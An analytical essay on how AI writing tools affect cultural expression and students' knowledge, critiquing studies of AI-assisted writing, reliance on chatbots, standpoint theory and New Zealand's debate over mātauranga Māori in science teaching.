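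The paper also reports that Indians modified suggestions more often than Americans, in 63.5 per cent of their texts against 59.4 per cent, and treats the difference as highly significant. The test is faulty. The researchers drew 100 random samples from the texts they already had, calculated both percentages in each, and compared the two sets of 100 percentages as if every one were new data. Drawing 10,000 samples would have made the test statistic about ten times larger without adding any texts. The reported variation in the two percentages (4.2 and 4.8 points) implies that the gap between them would typically vary by about 6.4 points from sample to sample, so a gap of 4.1 points could easily be due to chance.

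The paper's claim that Americans benefited more from the tool is also weak. Suggestions cut the average time per text by 35 per cent for Indians and 30 per cent for Americans, which is not a significant difference. Americans scored higher only when the researchers divided writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted, which lowers the score of anyone who accepts more suggestions. Two people who both write 24 words a minute would score 6 and 4 if one accepted four suggestions and the other six.

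### How alike the texts became

To compare the texts, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers (here 3,072 of them) so that similar texts get similar lists. The similarity of two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line adjusts for the lists' size. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Identical lists score 1, and lists with no overlap, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), score 0.

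The average similarity between an Indian text and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The table gives the size of this effect and of four related ones as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Texts compared | Rise in similarity with AI (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Indian with Indian | 0.26 |
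| American with American | 0.33 |
| Indian with American, both groups using AI | 0.44 |
| Indian with American, only the Indians using AI | 0.22 |
| Indian with American, only the Americans using AI | 0.12 |

Suggestions therefore made everyone's writing more alike, including within the American group. The claim that Indians moved towards American writing, rather than the reverse, depends on the difference between 0.22 and 0.12. Both figures are small, and the paper reports no test of whether they differ.

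The significance tests also overstate the evidence. The researchers assigned individual people to write with or without AI, but counted every pair of texts as a separate observation. The comparison between countries therefore had 6,960 observations from only 118 people. Each Indian participant contributed to 116 pairs, so one person with an unusual style could affect many of them. The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 did occur in these texts, but we can be less sure than the paper suggests that another 118 people would produce the same rise.

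The length of a text, as well as its content, can affect this measure. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined a finding that conservative discussion on Reddit had become more uniform after late 2022 while liberal discussion had changed much less. Comment length alone reproduced 81 per cent of the difference. Length is less of a concern in the experiment with Indian and American writers, because all four groups wrote texts of similar length. Liu and Shu also see little risk in one-off comparisons that use this type of embedding model.

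The researchers also trained a simple program to tell from the embeddings, without using cosine similarity, whether an Indian or an American had written a text. It was right 90.6 per cent of the time for texts written without AI and 83.5 per cent for texts written with it. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Always answering "Indian" would have been right 55 per cent of the time, since 36 of the 65 people using AI were Indian. The email task did not involve food or festivals, so AI probably changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. But 65 emails are very few to train and test a program on.

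A teacher might welcome some of this convergence, since Indians writing alone repeated words more than Americans did, and with AI their vocabulary became as varied as the Americans'. The loss is easier to see in the descriptions. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali alone mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, writing with AI, also mentioned lamps, along with fireworks, but ended with the phrase "filled with happiness and warmth", which could describe almost any festival. One participant writing alone described making Malabar-style biryani with nutmeg and serving it with date chutney, while one writing with AI praised biryani's rich flavours. Each pair compares different people, so nobody can know what the participants who used AI would have written alone.

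There is little evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three of the 36 Indians who wrote with AI named sushi as their favourite food, and none of the 24 who wrote without it did. Almost the same share wrote about Christmas with AI (14 per cent) as without it (12.5 per cent). No Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity the model suggested.

### Later experiments with other models

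In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) adapted the experiment for 149 new participants and again found that Indians relied on the AI's suggestions more than Americans did. But when participants saw a chart of values attributed to the AI before writing, the AI's share of their text fell by an average of 20 per cent.

A model built in the writer's own country may help only a little. In *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025), Indians wrote with suggestions from either GPT-4o or Sarvam-M, a model developed for Indian users. The groups without AI and with GPT-4o are the same size as in the first experiment, so they may be the same people, but the results for Sarvam-M are new. Texts written with Sarvam-M were only slightly closer to what Indians wrote without AI (an average similarity of 0.575,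 against 0.559 with GPT-4o). Sarvam-M suggested Diwali rather than Christmas, but 92 per cent of its first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, it suggested a barbecue.

The researchers then told Sarvam-M that it was helping an Indian user. All its first suggestions became Indian, but it still wrote phrases such as "spices that tell a story". A person who eats biryani every week is unlikely to describe it in such tourist-brochure language. Naming the country had changed what the model wrote about more than the point of view it wrote from.

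All these experiments used older models. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) used drafts from newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The final sample was 86 Japanese and 89 American employees, who each wrote three difficult emails to a boss in their own language, such as one refusing a task. They wrote the first alone. For each of the other two, they could call up a complete draft, which was blunt for one email and indirect and apologetic for the other. One person then counted apologies, softened requests and similar markers in every email.

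Writing alone, the Japanese used more of these markers than the Americans. The blunt draft lowered the Japanese count by 3.7 per 100 words, while the apologetic draft hardly changed it. For the Americans, the apologetic draft raised the count by 4.9 and the blunt one made little difference. Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft has more influence when it clashes with the writer's culture. Most of this effect may come from how far the writer's own style was from the draft. In both countries, about nine-tenths of the words in the finished emails came from the draft, so the writers whose style differed most from it would change the most. The researchers had also picked the drafts for their contrast, so everyday drafts would probably have smaller effects.

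A change of style is not in itself an epistemic injustice. Americans changed their style at least as much as the Japanese did, and an American whose email contains a few extra apologies has not been wronged as a knower. A change of style may become an injustice when the same people always have to adapt because others chose the default. Newer models do adapt to some extent, since they wrote more indirect drafts when prompted in Japanese than in English, but that does not help a student whose school or university requires her to write in English.

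### Whether the writer changes or only the text

A more uniform set of essays could mean that students have begun to think alike, or only that they have pasted in similar sentences. An early experiment favours the second explanation. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write argumentative essays alone, with the original GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made the essays more alike, which suggests that the extra training was a cause. The parts that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the loss of variety came almost entirely from the model's text.

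People may accept a suggestion without being persuaded by it. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write alongside AI, participants readily accepted text that they only loosely agreed with, often because it was well phrased. One said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default." Some resisted, including one who avoided the suggestions because they were so positive.

Writing with a language model can also change people's opinions. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with a deliberately opinionated model shifted their own views towards the model's. A student whose mind has been changed in this way may have no different account to give when somebody asks for her own, whereas a student who has only borrowed a sentence can still give one.

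Research on student essays has so far examined the essays more than the students who write them. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the US Electoral College, each under three different instructions. GPT-5 then scored the structure of every version. The essays became much more alike in cohesion (how well their parts connect), with variance, a measure of spread, falling by 70 to 78 per cent. But they became more varied in the number of perspectives they considered, and also in the depth of their arguments when the instruction specifically asked for a stronger structure and counterarguments.

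These results count against any simple claim that AI makes all writing the same. Less variation in cohesion may even be an improvement, since variation would fall if the model repaired the most disjointed essays and left the others alone. But the study cannot answer the question in its title, because the researchers did all the prompting and the students neither used the model nor saw its changes to their essays. A student working with a chatbot would reject some changes, argue with others and perhaps learn from a few.

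### Testimonial smothering

A student may also deliberately leave out something she knows. Dotson (2011) calls it testimonial smothering when a speaker cuts her testimony down to what she thinks her audience can take in. Dotson sets three conditions. What she leaves out must be risky to say, because being misunderstood could harm her or her community. Her audience must have shown her that it would not understand properly. And that failure must come, or seem to come, from pernicious ignorance, which is a reliable gap in someone's understanding that harms another person in the situation.

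Dotson gives the example of Cassandra Byers Harvin, a Black woman who was working in a public library when a white woman asked what she was researching. Harvin said it was raising Black sons in this society. The woman asked how that was different from raising white sons, in a tone that suggested Harvin was making something out of nothing. Harvin pretended to be short of time and ended the conversation.

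Teresa would be smothering her testimony if she still believed her family but left the wind out of her homework because her teacher had once laughed at the idea and she was afraid for her mark. It would not be smothering if she left it out because the chatbot had convinced her, or because its paragraph was already on the screen. The chatbot does not decide her mark, so it is not the audience she fears. But it could add to the pressure if she learned from its answers what her teacher would consider a proper answer.

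It could also relieve the pressure. In the think-aloud study described earlier, students often took questions to AI because they feared a person would judge them. A student might try out her account of the wind on a chatbot before sharing it in class, where a sceptical reply would do her more harm.

Researchers cannot tell from a finished essay which of these things has happened, but they could find out with a classroom study. They would first ask students in private what they know about some local question, then let them consult a chatbot and write an answer. Half of the students, chosen at random, would write for an examiner, and the rest for someone from their own community. Afterwards, the researchers would ask everyone in private again. Students whom the chatbot had persuaded would change their private answer. Students who were saving effort would leave out about as much whichever reader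 they wrote for. Students who were smothering their testimony would still report the knowledge in private, but would leave it out if they were writing for the examiner and include it if they were writing for the community reader.

Even then, the researchers would have to ask students why they had held back. A student may leave out the wind because the examiner's question asks for a month, which is tactful or obedient but does not meet Dotson's conditions. Fear of a reader can also lead people to use less of what AI writes. The blunt draft made up slightly less of Japanese employees' finished emails than the apologetic one did, and Sakai and colleagues suggest that the risk of offending a boss made them edit it more. Those employees feared a reader who expected their own style, whereas a student who fears a reader with no knowledge of her community has a reason to leave the model's wording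 alone.

### Reliance and checking

For *ChatGPT and epistemic dependency in African higher education*, Marah (2026) surveyed 452 university students in Burundi and Sierra Leone and interviewed some students. Students who used ChatGPT more tended to rely on it more, check information less and do less independent inquiry. The pattern varied by institution, which Marah takes as a sign that the technology does not have the same effect everywhere.

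The association between using ChatGPT and checking less does not establish that ChatGPT makes students stop checking. Students who never liked checking may be more likely to use ChatGPT. Something else may also cause both habits, such as the quality of a university's library. For example, most students at a university with a good library might check what they read and few might need a chatbot, while at a university with a poor library, checking would be difficult and most students might use a chatbot heavily.

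| | Heavy users who check | Light users who check |
|---|---|---|
| Good library | 16 of 20 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Poor library | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Both together | 40 of 100 (40%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Within each university, heavy and light users check equally often, but heavy users appear far less careful when a researcher combines the data from both universities. In this invented case, removing the chatbot would not make students check more, but a better library would. To find out whether ChatGPT itself reduces checking, researchers would need to give access to some students at random, or at least follow the same students as their use changes. Watching students check a claim would also be more reliable than asking how often they do it.

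*Epistemic authority and generative AI in learning spaces* (Jose, Cleetus and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that students now treat the chatbot as a higher authority than their teachers. It is an opinion piece based on other people's research, and not all of that research supports the argument. For the claim that students increasingly use ChatGPT to back up or contradict a teacher's feedback, it cites a 1980 collection of Michel Foucault's interviews, which predates ChatGPT. It also cites a study in which students were more willing to ask ChatGPT for feedback than to ask teachers or peers, although they were not convinced it was reliable. This suggests that the students saw ChatGPT more as a convenient source than as an authority, which agrees with the think-aloud study.

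They point out that students already challenge women and teachers of colour more than other teachers, and that a chatbot that seems objective could give students one more reason to. The chatbot's credibility excess would then harm a marginalised teacher, rather than a marginalised student as in the earlier examples. This idea deserves a proper test. Researchers could show students the same disagreement between a chatbot and a teacher, changing only the teacher's name.

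### When a chatbot gives access

Chatbots give some students access to knowledge that other institutions had kept from them. In *Generative artificial intelligence and epistemic (in)justice*, Olaniyan, Martins and Al Maqrashi (2026) interviewed ten university students, five from the Global North and five from the Global South. Students from the South often used AI out of necessity, because their universities lacked resources or the research they needed was behind a paywall. Those from the North found it convenient but could manage without it.

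This is a benefit by the standards of epistemic justice. A student who cannot read current research cannot easily take part in discussing it, and whether she can pay for a journal subscription has nothing to do with her ability. If she has no good library or knowledgeable teacher, it is fair to compare the chatbot's answer with whatever she would have used instead, which may be an old textbook or nothing at all. Critics of AI tend to compare it with the library or the teacher. A tool that makes her English sound more standard may also get her argument a fairer reading if examiners mark down unfamiliar phrasing, even though it makes her sound more like everyone else.

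The students from the South also worried about whether the answers were reliable and suited the local context. They had good reason to, because a chatbot's account of a paywalled article may leave out the method or get the finding wrong. A student who uses the chatbot because she cannot get past the paywall also cannot check its account against the article. Poor access could therefore produce the pattern Marah found, in which the students who use ChatGPT most check its answers least, even if they are not careless.

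A chatbot might help Teresa's cousin understand a marine biology paper that her school could never afford, but give her no information about the wind. In *Artificial Intelligence and the future of African higher education*, Woldegiorgis (2026) reviews the literature on African universities and expects AI to bring both wider access and a risk of intellectual dependency. He recommends building local infrastructure, datasets and models, and teaching students how AI works. The experiment with Sarvam-M suggests that a local model will not be enough if most of its training text was written elsewhere.

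The ten interviews suggest that advice to use chatbots less would affect students unequally, though they cannot show how common these experiences are and did not measure whether anyone learned more. The students from the North needed the tool least and were also more critical of its limits. Students without a library may share those doubts but, unlike students with one, have nowhere else to look up an answer.

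## When a student's own experience is good evidence against an AI answer

A student with no library can still compare a chatbot's answer with what she and her community have seen for themselves. Their experience may be strong or weak evidence, depending on whether the disputed claim is about what happens in a particular place, what a practice means to the people who follow it, what an experience was like, or what causes what in general.

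### Four kinds of claim

People who live in a place usually have good evidence of what happens there, because they see it on days when no researcher visits. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes how residents of Flint complained about their tap water within a month of the city's switch to river water. Michigan's environment department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. It later produced a report that put lead within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents worked with scientists who had laboratories and handed out sampling kits to their neighbours, and the tests showed that the report was false.

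However, lead has no colour, taste or smell. Flint's residents could tell that something was wrong with their water, but not that it contained lead. A family elsewhere whose water looks clear might trust their senses and drink lead for years.

A community has more authority over what its practices mean, because the meaning partly consists in how its members understand them. If a chatbot describes the haka only as a war dance, a Māori student whose family performs it at funerals can correct the answer. Her authority does not extend to everything people believe about a practice. Many Scots wear a clan tartan as a link to their medieval ancestors, and it does have that meaning for them, but most clan tartans date from the nineteenth century or later. Members of a community also disagree, so a student may know what a custom means to her own family but be wrong about what it means in the next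 village.

It is very hard to contradict people about what their own experiences were like. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* retells an example by Terri Elliot, in which one person approaches a building and sees an entrance, while a wheelchair user sees stairs and no ramp. If a guidebook calls the building easy to enter, the wheelchair user has good grounds to correct it. But people can misremember even their own experiences. Psychologists have found that patients tend to judge a painful medical procedure by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted.

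Experience is weakest as evidence about general causes, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Counts covering millions of births show no increase at full moon, yet many midwives and nurses believe there is one. They have attended far more births than most people who doubt it, but a hectic night under a full moon is easier to remember than a quiet one.

Experience can prompt a correction even when one person's account can't settle the question. In early 2020, doctors expected most people with mild Covid-19 to recover in about two weeks. Patients who were still ill months later found one another online, compared symptoms and named their condition long Covid. One person's exhaustion could have had many causes, but thousands of similar histories after the same infection gave researchers a pattern to investigate.

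Teresa's family is making a claim about what happens in one place, and they have seen the evidence every season. Their evidence is weaker for the claim that the wind makes the fish spawn, because they would see the same thing if the wind and the spawning both followed some other seasonal change.

### The chance that the family is right

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the chatbot's accuracy on this coast. Let *f* be the chance that the family is right on questions like this one, and *a* the chance that the chatbot is right. Assume that the question has two possible answers, "before March" and "after March", and that both are equally likely before anyone has spoken (even prior odds). Assume also that the family is no more likely to be wrong when the chatbot is wrong than when it is right (independent errors). If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance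 that it is the family is:

f(1 − a) ÷ [f(1 − a) + a(1 − f)]

The numerator is how often the family is right and the chatbot is wrong. The denominator adds the cases where the chatbot is right and the family is wrong. The table shows what to expect from 100 such questions if the family is right 80 per cent of the time. All the figures are invented.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Only the family is right | Only the chatbot is right | Chance that the family is right when they disagree |
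|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 18 | 8 ÷ 26 = 31% |
| 0.55 | 36 | 11 | 36 ÷ 47 = 77% |

If the chatbot is right nine times in ten, the teacher should side with it, though not with much confidence. If it does little better than a coin toss on questions about this coast, he should side with Teresa. Credibility excess here means using the first figure where the second applies. The mistake is easy to make because the chatbot may well answer nine in ten of the questions in his biology textbook correctly, and he assumes it will do as well on a bay that hardly anybody has written about. As the Igbo tests showed, a model can score almost perfectly in one setting and poorly in another.

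He could also misjudge the family by assuming that fishing people merely guess, and so set *f* at 0.5. Even with the correct figure for the chatbot, he would then give the family only a 45 per cent chance of being right and mark Teresa wrong. If he set *f* that low out of prejudice, this would be testimonial injustice as Fricker defines it.

Teresa also cannot set *f* at 0.8 out of loyalty. She would need some record of how often her family's expectations had matched the eggs they later found. Nobody is likely to have exact figures, but on these assumptions the more accurate source is always more likely to be right. Her family therefore has to be more reliable than the chatbot about this coast, whichever of them knows more biology.

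Other evidence can change the starting odds. If three-quarters of similar fish on other coasts spawn after March, the chance that the family is right drops from 77 to 52 per cent. But the teacher has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the chatbot said "after March" only because that is what happens on the other coasts, its answer adds nothing to what he already knew, and the chance that the family is right is 57 per cent.

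### When the errors are not independent

The family and the chatbot might share a source. Perhaps Teresa's grandfather learned part of what he knows from an old government leaflet whose text is also in the chatbot's training data. Where the leaflet is wrong, both will tend to be wrong.

In the second row of the table, the family and the chatbot would both be wrong on 9 questions in 100 if their errors were independent. Suppose the leaflet raises this to 15, while each remains as accurate as before. Then only the family is right on 30 questions and only the chatbot on 5, so the family is right in 86 per cent of their disagreements instead of 77. Shared errors make the more accurate source more likely to be right in a disagreement, so in the first row they would make the family less likely to be right. In the second row, they also lower the chance that an answer the two agree on is correct,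 from 83 to 77 per cent.

It matters even more whether the people on one side are independent of one another. Suppose that Teresa's mother, her uncle and a neighbour all say "before March", that each is right 80 per cent of the time, and that a chatbot which is right 90 per cent of the time disagrees. If the three work on different boats and have each looked for themselves, their individual odds of four to one multiply to 64 to one. Against the chatbot's nine to one, that gives them an 88 per cent chance of being right. If all three are repeating what Teresa's grandmother told them, they count as a single witness, and the chance is still 31 per cent.

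When weighing a community's knowledge, it helps to ask how its members reached their conclusions. Fishing crews who compare catches and argue about them check one another's mistakes, but a village where nobody may contradict the oldest fisherman relies on his observations alone. Three chatbots are less independent than three crews, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

This arithmetic doesn't help if the fish move according to the wind rather than the date. The student's account and the AI answer could then each be right in some years, and the teacher would need to change the question.

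### Standpoint theory

The calculation does not depend on whether Teresa's family is marginalised. From the 1970s onwards, feminist philosophers and social scientists developed standpoint theory, the view that social position can affect what people know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into three claims: knowledge is socially situated; marginalised groups are better placed to notice some things and ask some questions; and research, especially on power, should begin from their lives.

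The idea goes back to Hegel, who thought oppression is easier to understand from the slave's position than from the master's, and to Marx, whose followers said something similar about workers and owners. Part of the explanation is necessity. The Māori had to learn English to survive colonisation, while the colonisers could manage without learning Māori. The writer bell hooks, who grew up in small-town Kentucky, recalled that her community looked "both from the outside in and from the inside out".

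Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, calls the central idea of standpoint theory the inversion thesis. It holds that people whom others dismiss as uneducated or unreliable may know things that privileged people do not know, or prefer not to know. She reports that everyone in the debate agrees the theory must not assume that a group such as women has a fixed nature that makes its members think alike, or that oppressed people automatically know better. Everyone has a social location, but people have to reach a standpoint by examining how their location, and other people's, affects what they know. The philosopher Sandra Harding wrote that a feminist standpoint "is an achievement" and that nobody has one simply by claiming it.

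The work is usually collective. A woman whose husband beat her could easily think it was her own misfortune, or a normal part of marriage. When women compared their experiences and campaigned together, they could ask why such violence was so common and why people blamed the victims. Their campaigns also encouraged researchers to study violence against children, elderly people and men. Women did something similar on a smaller scale in Wendy Sanford's seminar on postpartum depression.

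According to *Standpoint Then and Now*, the advantage is probably limited to knowledge of the social world, because that is where groups' interests are most likely to affect what they believe. This seems right, and it means the theory gives Teresa no special authority on fish. Her family knows about the eggs from seeing them when they gut fish, and a wealthy biologist who had gutted as many would know just as much. Her position may help her with other questions, such as why no survey team ever asked her family, or why school questions about the sea are always phrased in months. Even then, she would have to think about how her school and her family differ, and many students who move between two such worlds every day never ask why the school's version counts as the answer.

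### If all knowledge has a location, who decides?

Critics such as Helen Longino and Susan Hekman see a contradiction in standpoint theory. Its proponents hold that nobody can judge from a neutral position, but also that some positions are better than others. The critics argue that without a neutral position, the theory leads to relativism, where each group has its own truth and nobody can correct anybody else.

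Harding replies by demanding more objectivity. What she calls strong objectivity requires researchers to examine their own starting assumptions as critically as their data, because a dominant group's assumptions tend to go unnoticed. This is good advice, but it does not settle a disagreement between two groups that have both followed it.

Wylie offers a better answer, starting from the point that no knowledge claim can fully meet all the familiar standards at once, such as fitting the evidence, being consistent, explaining things and agreeing with what is already well established. She also distinguishes two ways to fit the evidence. A claim has empirical depth if it is faithful to a rich body of local evidence, and breadth if it holds across many different settings. The family's account of spawning has the depth needed for a question about one bay, while the textbook's has the breadth needed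 for a question about the species.

On this view, we have to find out whether a social position helps with a particular question. This avoids relativism, because Teresa's family could turn out to be wrong by standards that they themselves accept when they cut open a fish. It also means that standpoint theory no longer offers a general rule for siding with marginalised people, in a classroom or elsewhere, though its main defenders say they never meant it as one.

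### What disadvantaged students are owed

In *What are schools for?*, the sociologist Michael Young argues that respect for students' experience could also harm them if a school gave them little else. He had helped to create the opposing view as a leading figure in an early 1970s movement that studied the curriculum as an expression of power. He came to think that this approach explained who controlled school knowledge but offered little guidance on what schools should teach.

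Young now distinguishes "knowledge of the powerful", which high-status people control and have access to, from "powerful knowledge", which provides reliable explanations or new ways of thinking, whoever discovered it. Robert Boyle was a gentleman, for example, but his law holds for people of any class. Everyday knowledge, in Young's view, tells people how to deal with particular situations and cannot supply general principles. School may be disadvantaged children's only chance to learn such principles, so building the curriculum around their experience to validate it "does them no service" if it leaves them where they started. In *Overcoming the crisis in curriculum theory* (2013), he concludes that a curriculum should start from what students are entitled to know.

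He is right that Teresa is entitled to learn more than her family knows. With only their knowledge, she could not explain why the same fish spawns later on a colder coast, and she would find it hard to become a marine biologist. But his argument doesn't favour the chatbot's answer over her family's, because "after March" is just as particular as "before March". The powerful knowledge here would be an account of what triggers spawning and how it varies with the water, which Teresa could use to work out why her family might be right.

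Young also separates the two types of knowledge too sharply. "The fish spawn when this wind sets in" is a generalisation over many years, although it may hold only for one coast, and a general theory of spawning has to fit what people observe in particular bays. Young accepts that teachers must take account of the local knowledge that pupils bring to school. He rejects it only as the basis of the curriculum, and a teacher can agree with him on that and still believe Teresa about the eggs.

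### Deferring to whoever is in the room

Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but objects to how people often apply it. He describes a phone call with Helen, a freelance journalist who had given up on a story because she did not know what it was like to be Black. She offered to pass him her notes. Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor whose parents had entered the United States as skilled workers, and he had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. He thinks that if he had, they would probably never have spoken.

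Táíwò argues that immigration rules, money and schooling determine who reaches a newsroom or a university, so the members of a marginalised group who get there tend to differ from those who do not. Deferring to them gives more influence to the group's most advantaged members, though it may feel like listening to the most affected people. It also lets everyone else avoid responsibility for working out what is true. Táíwò calls pain "a poor teacher" and doubts that suffering gives people insight.

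A teacher makes Helen's mistake when he asks the only student with a coastal surname what her people believe about the fish. If the student is Teresa, he may learn something. If she is the cousin who grew up inland and has never heard the wind's name, he has put her on the spot, and her guess will pass for local knowledge. In the calculation, *f* applies only to people who have watched the fish, whatever their family background.

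Táíwò grants that deference is often an improvement on what came before, and that the person in the room may well know more than anyone else there. A teacher who has ignored coastal students for ten years would do better to believe one of them than to keep ignoring them all. But Táíwò wants people to build new rooms rather than choose who speaks in the old ones, as the residents of Flint did when they brought in the scientists. Táíwò himself answered Helen by suggesting that they write something together.

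### Mātauranga Māori and the science classroom

New Zealand's dispute over Indigenous knowledge in schools is a harder case than Teresa's because it concerns a whole body of knowledge. Mātauranga Māori is what the Indigenous Māori people know and how they come to know it. It includes meanings, histories and practical skills as well as observations of nature. In 2021, a government working group on the NCEA, the main secondary-school qualification, proposed giving mātauranga Māori equal status with other bodies of knowledge and adding a course in which students would discuss how Europeans had used science to justify colonisation.

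In a letter to the *New Zealand Listener*, *In defence of science*, Clements and Cooper (2021) and five other professors at the University of Auckland objected to treating Indigenous knowledge as equal to science. They called Indigenous knowledge "critical for the preservation and perpetuation of culture and local practices", but said that as a means of discovering universal truths, "it falls far short of what we can define as science itself". Equal treatment, they argued, would "patronise and fail indigenous populations", who would do better to take part in science with everyone else. They added that science "itself does not colonise", though people have used it to aid colonisation, and that it has roots in Egypt, Mesopotamia, India and the Islamic world.

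More than 2,000 people, including Hendy and Wiles, signed an open letter in reply. *A Response from Shaun Hendy and Siouxsie Wiles* reprints it. The signatories held that mātauranga has always included methods that overlap with the scientific method, and that it is "far more than just equivalent to or equal to 'Western' science". They called its perspectives "unique and complementary" to those of other traditions. They also rejected the defence of science's record, writing that "colonisation, racism, misogyny, and eugenics have each been championed by scientists", and blamed this record for people's mistrust of science.

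RNZ's *University academics' claim mātauranga Māori 'not science' sparks controversy* (2021) reported that the University of Auckland and the Royal Society distanced themselves from the professors. The New Zealand Ecological Society affirmed the "equal status" of mātauranga and Western science and considered both valid parts of the science curriculum. The professors stood by their claim that mātauranga "is not science" and complained that writers on mātauranga disagreed about what it was.

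The two sides were partly arguing about different kinds of claim. The professors had in mind claims about general causes, where experience without controlled comparison is the weakest evidence. The signatories emphasised ways of seeing the world, where a community has the most authority. Much of mātauranga fits neither category. The maramataka, for example, is a Māori calendar that uses the moon, the stars and seasonal signs to time fishing and planting. If it indicates that eels will run on certain nights in a certain river, that is a claim about what happens in a particular place. A community that has watched the river for generations may well be right, and others can check the claim by netting the river on those nights.

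Whether such a claim is labelled "science" does not settle whether it is true. The professors set the bar too high when they asked for universal truths, because much scientific work is local too. A survey of one fishery is still scientific even if it is useless in the next bay. Their request that mātauranga face criticism if it enters the science classroom is more reasonable. The open letter's declaration that mātauranga is "not lesser" does not help a teacher when the calendar and a survey disagree about the eels. She would have to ask what each is based on, as she would with any two sources.

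Scientists promoted eugenics, and students should learn about it. This history is a good reason to ask who designed a study and whom they left out, but it does not make a particular finding about eels false. *In defence of mātauranga Māori* (Waitoki, 2022) describes the professors as morally outraged by the proposal to teach Māori students about science's colonising history. A school can teach that history in full whatever it decides about the calendar.

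The argument has since moved from what counts as science to who designs the curriculum. In August 2026, the New Zealand Government's *Updated science and social sciences curriculum prepares students for a changing world* (2026) announced new content for younger pupils, which schools will begin to use in 2027. The education minister, Erica Stanford, promised that the content would teach pupils to "question, test ideas, weigh evidence". Her government calls its approach "knowledge-rich", and the case for it resembles Young's.

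A month later, the Waitangi Tribunal criticised the same approach in schools that teach in the Māori language. The Tribunal hears claims that the Crown has broken its 1840 treaty with the Māori. *What happened to the uniquely Indigenous Māori curriculum?* (Moss, 2026) summarises its report. Moss works for a teachers' union and gave evidence against the reforms. Māori educators had written their own framework, Te Tīrewa, and the Tribunal found that the Crown breached the treaty by sidelining it without meaningful Māori involvement. It described the result as a "curriculum delivered in te reo Māori [the Māori language] rather than a Māori curriculum". Stanford had told parliament that nobody had written a word of the new curriculum when she took office. Moss cites ministry documents showing that the framework was complete by then and that parts of the curriculum were already in classrooms.

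Moss mainly objects that Western subjects now provide the structure and mātauranga has to fit inside it. Teresa's family would recognise the problem, since their wind has to be restated as a month before the school can mark it. Testing individual claims cannot resolve this, because a curriculum could include only true statements about eels and still leave out the calendar that connects them. The Tribunal's findings rest on what the Crown owes Māori under the treaty, not on whether mātauranga is science.

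## Classroom practices for checking AI answers against experience

In the summer of 2026, teachers in Charleston, South Carolina, watched a trainer ask an AI tool for a map of the world. The map labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa". The trainer recommends this demonstration for pupils who trust AI too much, according to Gecker and Bynum (2026) in *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI*.

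The demonstration works because everyone in the room can spell Egypt, and it will stop working once the tools draw the map correctly. It helps little with the fish on Teresa's coast, where a wrong month looks as plausible as the right one and no atlas has the answer. Charleston's course for students advises them to always verify facts from AI. Teresa can verify an answer about the fish only if her class accepts her family's observations as a source to check it against.

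### Experience first

*The gap between facts and understanding* (Burzlaff, 2026) describes a seminar at Cornell University on recorded interviews with Holocaust survivors. Students watch an interview before they use any AI. They then upload the transcript to an AI tool, run prompts the class wrote together, and compare the output with what they saw. If they think the output is wrong, they have to say how they know.

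In one interview, a survivor described meeting her brother in Auschwitz, and the AI tool interpreted the reunion as comforting. The student who had watched the interview knew that the survivor had seen her brother being led to the gas chambers. Another student rejected the tool's claim that a survivor's tone was flat and detached, because she had seen the survivor's hand gestures and facial expressions.

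Burzlaff insists on this order because students who haven't watched the interview can only compare AI output with more AI output. He also lets students see the tool work well early in the course, because he thinks those who see it fail too soon dismiss it as useless. In one case, the tool detected that a survivor kept saying "no question about it" at moments of intense recall.

The evidence is one teacher's account of his own course. He reports that students began by asking whether they could use AI and later asked what it was missing, but he did not measure what they learned. The comparison was also uneven, because the students had the video and the tool had only the transcript. Some models can now process video, so a class should give them the recording before concluding that AI cannot interpret a gesture. The example of the brother may not depend on the video. If the survivor said aloud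 what happened to him, it was in the transcript and the tool misread it.

Students can find it difficult to explain how they know something. Eaton, Harris and Vearncombe (2025), in *Student Evaluative Judgements of Writing and Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 35 Canadian undergraduates who had all passed a university writing course. Most struggled to state any standard they used to judge AI output, and some said they relied on intuition. Most of them also reviewed a flawed draft written by either ChatGPT or a researcher. In both cases, they could usually assess the structure but had trouble with the ideas. Teresa can explain how she knows more easily, because "I cut the fish open and the eggs were gone" is a complete answer. Experience-first comparison probably suits claims about what happens in a place better than judgements of quality.

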